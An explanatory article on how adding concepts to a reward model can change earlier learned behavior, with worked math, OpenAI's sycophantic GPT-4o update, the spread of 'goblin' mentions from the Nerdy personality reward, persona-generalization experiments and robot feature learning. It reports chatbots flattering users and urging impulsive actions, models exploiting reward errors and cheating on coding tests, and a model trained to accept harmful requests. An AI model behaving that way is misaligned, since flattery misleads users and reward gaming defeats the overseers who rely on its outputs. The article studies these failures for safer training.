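# Preserving earlier learned behavior when new concepts are added to a reward model

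## What a reward model learns and how an addition can change it

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated image or a robot's movement. Developers use the scores to train a second system, the policy, which learns over many rounds to produce whatever scores well. They work this way because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) surveys how learning from rewards has since spread to code, images, video and robots.

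Developers tend to change a reward model after building it. When they find a gap, such as a kind of dangerous advice that scores too high, they add a new concept, a new objective or new data. By then they have usually tested the old version and accepted how it behaves, and the addition can change that behavior in cases they don't think to retest.

Part of the problem has long been known as catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. But a chatbot trained on a reward model can also change even when the reward model keeps every score its developers checked.

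### From preference pairs to scores

A user asks a home-repair chatbot how to hang a picture. Answer A lists four short steps. Answer B spends three paragraphs on the history of picture rails before giving the instructions. A human labeler picks A. The two answers and the label make one preference pair, and a reward model typically learns from tens of thousands of such pairs.

The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the reward head, which turns the internal representation of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect numbers with choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of the two strengths combined. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as $e^{r}$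 and divides through, which leaves

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 82%. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

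$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

The loss here is 0.20, and it would be 1.70 if the two scores were swapped. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Each pair pushes its margin up with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 for this pair and 0.82 for the swapped one. The model tends to rank pairs that illustrate a new concept incorrectly at first, so each of them pushes harder on the weights than an old pair that the model already ranks correctly.

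### From scores to a policy

The chatbot now trains on the scores, though not on the scores alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point. The second term is the KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence). It measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted from the starting ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

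They also give the exact solution, which real training only approximates:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its score, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the untrained chatbot gives answer A 60% of the time, B 39% of the time, and in the remaining 1% an answer C, which buries the steps under a dozen safety warnings and scores 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained chatbot gives A about 97% of the time. Because all the answers share the total $Z(x)$, raising the score of one lowers the probability of every other answer.

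### Why raw scores do not compare

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the picture question doesn't change the margins, so the loss stays the same. The policy also stays the same, because the extra factor appears in every term of $Z(x)$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

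Training on preference pairs therefore does not determine that amount, and two versions of a reward model can settle on different amounts for each prompt. A developer who sees the average score rise from 1.2 to 3.4 after an update learns almost nothing from the rise and has to compare margins and rankings instead. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this problem when they wanted to take the median or minimum score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Models that learn from absolute ratings of single answers don't have this problem.

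Doubling every score doesn't change any rankings, but it doubles every margin and has exactly the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. Developers therefore commonly rescale scores before comparing reward models.

### Four ways to add a concept

Suppose the makers of the home-repair chatbot want a safety rule that advice on household wiring must tell the reader to switch off the power first. When a user asks how to replace a light switch, the old reward model scores a brisk answer that skips this step at 1.8 and a slower one that includes it at 0.8.

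The simplest addition is a new term in a weighted sum,

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{old}}(x,y) + w\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the answer contains the warning and 0 otherwise. The old model stays untouched. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a design of this kind, with a rule-based safety score on top of a reward model that measures only helpfulness, and a repeated cycle of fitting the safety weights and then checking the combined reward. In the light-switch case the careful answer wins as soon as $w$ exceeds 1.

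Developers can also add an input feature if the reward model computes its score from a short list of measured quantities, as some do, especially in robotics. If they keep the old weights fixed, the result resembles the weighted sum. If they refit all the weights, the old ones can change, because an old feature may have been partly standing in for the new one. For instance, answer length may have raised the score partly because longer answers more often mentioned the power.

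Developers can also continue training the existing weights on pairs that illustrate the rule. This needs no new parts, but the same weights also produce the scores for picture hanging. To a first approximation, a small training step on the new pairs lowers the loss on the old pairs if the gradients for the two sets point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions. *HPSv3++* (2026), an update of a model that scores generated images, removes the conflicting part of each step before applying it.

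A local edit changes a few chosen weights and leaves the rest frozen. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits only the reward head. It does this to weaken an unwanted concept, such as a bias toward long or confident answers, but the same mechanics apply to adding one. It estimates the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to the concept, then subtracts part of the reward head's component along that direction. It uses the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed limit. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of misleading style cues, by an average of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the better of two methods that trained the model further. On one of the five models, both further-training methods lowered accuracy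 on a second test of style conflicts, while the edit raised it by almost 19 points.

The edit is local in the weights, but it can affect behavior broadly. It shifts the score of every answer whose representation has a component along the chosen direction, whatever the topic. A limit on the drop in average accuracy restricts only the net loss, so improvements on some cases can hide new errors on old ones.

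### Where old behavior can change

An addition can most obviously change the scores on old cases, which is where catastrophic forgetting shows up. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on sequences of text tasks, and with plain sequential training its scores on earlier tasks ended up on average 40 points below their best. A method that confines each task's changes to separate directions reduced the drop to 9 points. These experiments did not use reward models, and reward models do not always forget. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tested successive reward models from a chatbot in production on earlier batches of preference data and found that scores were stable or slightly better. Each new version seems to have kept the earlier batches in its training set, which makes it much easier to preserve old scores than training on new data alone.

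The balance between objectives can also shift while each component of the reward stays the same. A safety term with a larger weight can override a helpfulness score that hasn't changed. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, which explains the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, says that the set of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behavior that training produces. Testing each component separately cannot catch this kind of change, so someone has to test their weighted sum.

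Finally, the policy can change even if every old test score stays the same. In the picture question, if the safety scorer gives credit for any warning, answers A and B keep their scores of 2.0 and 0.5 because they contain none, and the stored test pair passes with the same margin. Answer C contains a warning, so it gains the full weight $w$. No labeler ever compared C with another answer, because the old chatbot almost never produced it.

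| Answer to the picture question | Before training | Old reward | Safety weight 2 | Safety weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four short steps | 60% | 96.8% | 95.3% | 12.9% |
| B: history of picture rails | 39% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| C: steps buried in warnings | 1% | 0.03% | 1.6% | 86.7% |

Either weight fixes the light-switch answer. The side effect is barely visible with a weight of 2, but with a weight of 5 the chatbot lectures nearly everyone who asks about hanging a picture.

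The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is well documented. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that policy training moves a chatbot toward outputs unlike those in the reward model's data. The scores that matter most are therefore often untested. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size that differed only in their random seeds. The models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs, but when two from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. An update that starts from the old weights should change the scores less than a fresh pretraining run would, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

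An addition can also change a reward model's margins, the gaps between the scores it gives different answers. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the policy's likely answers receive scores that are too close together. Accuracy is a poor guide in practice too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models of similar accuracy led to clearly different amounts of over-optimization, where the policy exploits errors in the scores. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it was only 0.22 to 0.38 across three benchmarks. I would discount these correlations somewhat, since all the models scored between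 73% and 76% on at least one of the benchmarks, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation.

The policy can also forget independently of the reward model, because new training overwrites its weights too. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) followed an agent that learned a series of tasks and measured how well its reward head still distinguished success from failure on a task that the policy always forgot. In three runs, the reward head kept 99%, 106% and 101% of its original discrimination, although the experimenters had predicted that it would forget. The reward head was trained on stored episodes throughout, so the result applies to reward models trained this way, but it shows that a policy can lose a skill while the reward signal stays intact.

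### Choosing what to preserve

Some changes to earlier rankings are desirable. The brisk light-switch answer used to win, and the safety rule is meant to make it lose. An update that preserved every earlier ranking would preserve this defect too. The chatbot's makers want the light-switch ranking to flip and the picture ranking to stay, but they can't determine from any property of the training method which rankings should change.

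They have to choose a preservation set, which consists of stored test cases whose results the update should leave unchanged. The light-switch pair goes into a separate set, with its label reversed, to check that the rule works. Some cases will be hard to place, such as whether an answer about changing a light bulb should start with the breaker. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, where a behavior that used to comply degrades, from alignment conflict, where two norms in force at the same time are incompatible. They find that most existing methods deal only with forgetting. Better retention can't resolve a conflict, because somebody has to decide which norm takes priority. The preservation set also becomes outdated, because old test data may no longer resemble what users ask. The picture example suggests adding answers sampled from the newly trained policy, since answer C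 probably couldn't have entered the set any other way.

With the set fixed, developers can count what broke. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure for image classifiers and define the negative flip rate over $N$ test cases as

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\,(1 - n_i),$$

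where $o_i$ is 1 if the old version gets case $i$ right and 0 if it does not, and $n_i$ records the same for the new version. The product is 1 only for a negative flip. For a reward model, getting a case right means giving a preference pair a positive margin.

Average accuracy hides these flips because gains cancel losses. If a reward model goes from 700 correct pairs in 1,000 to 720, it may have fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed 70 and broken 50. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if one replaced the other. Copying the old model would reduce the rate to zero but fix no errors, so the rate means little without a measure of whether the model learned the new concept.

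A count of negative flips misses pairs whose margin shrinks but stays positive. For example, a drop in margin from 1.5 to 0.1 is not a negative flip. But for a policy that starts with even odds between the two answers and trains with $\beta = 0.5$, it lowers the odds of the better answer from about 20 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

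## Two OpenAI updates in which an added reward changed other behavior

OpenAI has publicly explained two cases in which a reward unintentionally changed ChatGPT's behavior. In April 2025, a new reward signal helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. From late 2025, a reward meant for one optional personality led it to mention goblins to people who had never chosen that personality. Both cases occurred in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so they show what can go wrong under real conditions. They are weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the added reward.

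### A reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on in spring 2025. Engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it before launch. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

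The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measures.

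Thumbs ratings are useful data, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the person rating a flattering response is also the person being flattered. Someone who asks whether to leave a steady job and sell a doubtful invention may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and give it a thumbs-up long before facing the consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also lists thumbs data among the ordinary ways the company shapes its models, so the new element in April may have been the separate reward signal rather than the use of thumbs data.

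The result was worse than compliments. OpenAI writes that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

### How two acceptable signals can fail together

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. One answer candidly names the flaws, and the other flatters. On the old reward signal the candid answer wins by 0.3. On a new signal, trained on thumbs, it loses by 0.6. If the weights sum to one and new signals hold a total weight of $w$, the candid answer's margin in the combined reward is

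$$m(w) = 0.3\,(1-w) - 0.6\,w = 0.3 - 0.9\,w.$$

The margin reaches zero at $w = 1/3$. When the new signals have more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward, even though the old signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same amount as before.

Now suppose two teams each propose a new signal with a weight of 0.2, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 higher on each. The last column of the table comes from the previous section's formula for the trained policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a chatbot that initially gives the two answers equally often.

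| Combined reward | Margin of the candid answer | How often the chatbot flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Old signal only | 0.30 | 5% |
| One new signal, weight 0.2 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Both new signals, total weight 0.4 | −0.06 | 65% |

Each team tests its own signal, finds that the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, and approves the change. The merged reward then reverses that ranking. Even in the separate tests, a single new signal cut the margin between the two answers by more than half and made flattery more than four times as common, but a count of negative flips would have missed this warning.

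The threshold is one third of the total weight, whether or not the weights sum to one. If the old signal kept a weight of 1 and the new signals were added to it, the ranking would reverse once the new weights totaled more than 0.5, which is again a third of the whole. The teams' two weights of 0.2 would then total 0.4, and the candid answer would still rank higher by a small margin. A developer can therefore learn little from one weight without knowing the others, and a team that tests its own signal in isolation doesn't know what other teams are about to add.

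It is also hard to say which signal caused the reversal, because the candid answer wins again if either one is removed, and neither does visible damage alone. OpenAI's real update was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals but could have encouraged flattery in other ways. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. To separate the effects of just three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. It reports no such runs and says that each change "may have played a part".

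### Why the launch tests passed

Because OpenAI evaluated the merged model as well as its parts, the failure can't be put down to separate testing alone. The merged model went through four kinds of check:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, the ones that could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
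- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step known in the company as a "vibe check". Some of them felt that its behavior was slightly off.

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had therefore never strictly validated the old model's relative candor, which depended on the primary reward signal having enough influence, and had no stored test that would detect its loss.

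Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up will tend to get more of them in a test, even if its answers are no better in other ways. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also depend on what users like in the short run. A good result is therefore some evidence that the training had its intended effect, but it can't show whether the training was well designed.

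OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning had been. The company writes that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and lost the argument, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, states that the team found the candidate, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often.

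If the newspaper is right, the lack of a sycophancy test mattered less than OpenAI's account suggests, because people had already found the defect without one. OpenAI had no rule for what to do when a few experienced testers disagreed with the metrics.

### The rollback and the promised changes

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company softened much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

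OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. It would treat behavior problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let some users opt into an early "alpha" phase, and give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. It would also announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything.

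These are mostly changes to testing and approval. For the reward itself, OpenAI promised in its first account to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, or to check how much influence the primary signal keeps whenever it adds a new one. A sycophancy test guards against a repeat of this failure, but not against the growth of some other trait that the primary signal may be holding in check without anyone having noticed.

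In the first account, OpenAI also promised a choice of several personalities as a remedy, reasoning that a single default manner could not suit 500 million weekly users. ChatGPT later offered a personality called Nerdy.

### The Nerdy reward and the goblins

Users who picked the Nerdy personality got a system prompt that described an enthusiastic, playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward signal designed to encourage this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces what happened next.

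After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

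With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and this time investigators looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as any other response. This suggested that the personality's training was responsible, though the playful system prompt alone could have explained part of the difference.

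OpenAI then compared answers to the same task from its reinforcement learning runs, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them and some without. The Nerdy reward stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. But even if the reward responded only to playfulness, training would still make goblins more common if playful answers often contain them.

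OpenAI tracked the two words over the course of training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. Surprisingly, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, even though training applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present.

Creature words could have risen by the same proportion in Nerdy and other responses and still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy ones. In a hypothetical case, they go from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 5 in 100, and from 1 in 8,000 other answers to 5 in 8,000. Both rates grow fivefold, but nearly all users outside Nerdy would still notice nothing, and a test of a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably find no creature words before or after the rise.

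### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI attributes the later growth to a feedback loop in the training data. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained creature words, so the model produced more of these words during reinforcement learning. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words still more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

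Once the habit is in the fine-tuning data, removing the reward no longer removes the habit. In the notation of the previous section, the habit now comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rather than $r$, and a KL penalty, if developers use one, keeps the policy close to a starting model that already mentions goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

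Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed its mentions of goblins. It was too late to retrain the model, so OpenAI added an instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction says the model must not mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

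That command works because an instruction leaves the trained weights unchanged. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an instruction can suppress a trained tendency, using a far more serious behavior. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from zero to 100%. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, the trained model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, compared with none before the training. OpenAI had used the same kind of remedy on the Sunday night of the sycophancy episode, as a stopgap before the rollback.

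OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. It did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, which would test this directly. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the growth outside Nerdy came from reinforcement learning and how much from recycled outputs. OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for nerdy playfulness favored goblins.

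### A changed balance and a reward that spread

The flattery and the goblins look like similar accidents, and both could have happened without the primary reward model forgetting anything, but they happened at different points in training. If OpenAI's assessment of the GPT-4o update is right, the combined reward had come to favor flattery, and training then produced the behavior that scored best. In that case, a policy better trained on that reward would have flattered at least as much. OpenAI could have found the error before training by scoring candid and flattering answers with the combined reward.

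The same test would have missed the spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy condition. No reward signal that OpenAI identified favored creature words outside that condition. In the exact solution for the policy, each prompt has its own formula, and a reward that applies only under one system prompt does not affect the formulas for prompts without it. A perfectly trained policy would therefore have confined the increase in creature words to Nerdy conversations. Real training adjusts one set of weights used for all prompts, so a change that raises the score in one condition can alter answers in another.

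The stored scores in a preservation set don't help against spread, because the Nerdy reward never scored ordinary conversations and so had no earlier ranking there to preserve. Developers have to sample the trained policy's answers to prompts where the new reward did not apply and compare them with the old policy's answers. They also need a large sample, because mentions of goblins were rare outside Nerdy, and some way to notice differences they hadn't thought to look for. OpenAI's audit of verbal habits included the right words because one researcher had happened to come across them.

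### When learned behavior leaves its training context

Zhao and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which OpenAI did not report doing, and one of the behaviors they tested was mentioning goblins. They trained small models under one system prompt and then tested them under others. The training was supervised, so the models learned by imitating examples, without a reward. For the goblin data, the researchers had a language model answer varied user requests and include the word "goblin" in every answer.

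They defined narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding any prompt that asks for the behavior. A high value means the model shows the behavior mainly under the training prompt. Combining 15 training prompts, two models and four behaviors (goblins, sycophancy, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests) gave them 120 trained models to compare.

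The spread varied greatly with the prompt. Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" turned up almost everywhere, while those learned under some other prompts stayed confined. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, shown when it has no special instructions, which influences its behavior under every other prompt. Training that changes the default would then spread widely. To test this, before any training on the new behavior, they averaged each model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far each average was from the default's. The farther a prompt was from the default, the more confined the behavior learned under it later stayed, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squared, these correlations suggest that distance accounts for about half of the variation in the Qwen model and a third in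 the Llama model.

The researchers also tested which part of the input the habit depended on. At a single layer of a trained model, they replaced the internal activity at certain positions with that of the untrained model. For a narrow goblin habit, the replacement worked best at the system prompt. For the habit learned under the helpful-assistant prompt, it worked best at the markers that open the model's own turn. Those markers come before every reply, whatever the system prompt, so a habit that depends on them could appear in any reply.

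Behavior learned under a specific system prompt also spread more widely if the model had first been trained on some behavior without a system prompt. The effect was largest when both rounds trained the model to mention goblins, where narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. That drop overstates the effect, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins under its default prompt.

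In a cleaner experiment that avoided the problem, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model with a playful prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default, and only then taught it new behavior. Sycophancy learned afterwards was much less confined, with its narrowness falling from 26.0 to 5.6, but narrowness for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Extra training of any kind may account for part of even the larger drop. When the researchers instead matched two unrelated personas to each other, the distance to the default hardly changed, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell to 16.9.

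These results help explain how ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins could have spread beyond its Nerdy personality. Training a chatbot in many stages, some with personality prompts and some without, may draw those personalities toward the default, so that a habit rewarded in one spreads to the rest. However, nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether Nerdy was close to ChatGPT's default persona, and models with 4 or 8 billion parameters may not behave like a much larger one.

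Zhao and colleagues also tried to prevent the spread by adding a KL penalty that holds a chosen reference persona in place while the model learns something else. In supervised training, the penalty confined behaviors that would otherwise have generalized. Their reinforcement learning experiment is closer to OpenAI's situation because it involves training on a reward. Without the penalty, the model learned to exploit its reward in 42% to 55% of cases. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

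### Character training that stays narrow

Anthropic has had the opposite problem with its Claude models. Writing for the company's interpretability team, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Taken at face value, this is evidence against concluding from the goblin case that a rewarded style will spread to all of a model's behavior.

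The disagreement is smaller than it seems, partly because the two companies were looking for different things. Anthropic wants a trait to hold in unfamiliar situations, so a trait that appears in only a few of them counts as a failure. OpenAI wanted to keep a habit within one personality, so even a little spread beyond it counted as a failure. The goblin habit would count as narrow by the measure Zhao and colleagues use. With the invented rates above, the gap between Nerdy and other answers grows from about 1 percentage point to about 5, so the habit becomes more specific to Nerdy even as its rate multiplies everywhere else.

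The content of the training matters too. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough, while teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others carried over to very different situations, as did training on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The goblin habit may have spread so easily because a goblin fits into almost any metaphor, while a principle of conduct changes an answer only if the model recognizes it as relevant. However, no one has compared the two kinds of training in the same model.

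Published cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI investigated the goblins because people kept seeing them. Nobody would have had a reason to write a post about a personality reward that affected only the intended personality, so a developer can't use two published accidents to estimate how often added rewards change other behavior.

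## Robots taught a new feature or a new style

Robotics researchers can often measure how far an update strays from the true reward, because they define that reward themselves. They hide it from the robot, add one concept to what the robot has learned, and compare the result with the hidden reward. Chatbot developers can't make this comparison, because nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot.

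Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, did this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The arm judges a path by a few features, such as its height above the table and the tilt of the cup. In their update rule the features act as penalties, so the arm looks for the path $\tau$ with the lowest total cost

$$C(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\tau),$$

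where $\Phi_i(\tau)$ adds up feature $i$ along the path and $\theta_i$ is its weight. With only height and tilt on the list, the arm may carry the coffee straight over a laptop. A person sees this and pushes the arm aside.

### How the robot detects a missing feature

The push must mean something, but a robot that knows only height and tilt can interpret it only as a message about height or tilt. To avoid this mistake, the robot first estimates how well its features explain the push. The journal version, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gives the estimate for physical corrections as

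$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H\rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^*\rVert^2}.$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's push and $a_H^*$ is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A push straight down toward the table wastes little effort, so $a_H$ is close to $a_H^*$ and confidence is high. A sideways push away from the laptop changes neither height nor tilt, so $a_H^*$ is zero. The known features then explain none of the person's effort, and confidence is low.

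If the robot's confidence falls below a set threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. A clumsy push about a known feature also wastes effort and lowers confidence, so a high threshold will produce some needless requests.

### Teaching and adding the feature

The person teaches with feature traces, in which the feature should be strongest at the start and fall steadily to the end. To teach "over the laptop", they place the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels safe, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

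A single trace yields many comparisons, because each position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 positions gives $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use to compare answers. Additional pairs train the network to give all traces about the same high value at the start and about the same low value at the end.

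The robot then appends the new feature to its list with a weight of exactly 0.0 and returns to the push that it could not explain. If $\tau$ is the planned path and $\tau_H$ the path after the push, the general rule for updating the weights is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big),$$

with a step size $\alpha$. The push lowered the laptop feature, so the laptop penalty rises. The rule also moves the weight of every other feature that the push happened to change. Bobu and colleagues' own implementation is more cautious and moves only the weight of the feature that changed most, since earlier work had found that people more easily correct one thing at a time. Right after teaching, that is the new feature.

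### How well the expanded reward worked

The researchers tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints in three tasks. In each task, the arm knew two features and lacked a third: closeness to a laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one of the known ones. It gave cup tilt no weight, to check whether the method would learn to ignore it.

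The baseline was a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. It received the known features as inputs and had more data, with an average of 61 positions per demonstration compared with 39 per trace. The expanded reward was still closer to the true reward on 10,000 test positions, for every number of traces from one to ten (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < .0001). Paths planned with the expanded reward for 100 random pairs of start and goal also did better under the true reward (p = .0001).

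Twelve volunteers, all with a technical background, then taught the three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = .096), though a sample of twelve could easily miss a real difference. A reward that combined known features with one volunteer-taught feature still beat the baseline, but in the 2022 version, a reward built entirely from volunteer-taught features did not. One noisy feature does limited harm when the others are reliable, which is a good reason to add to a tested set of features instead of relearning all of them.

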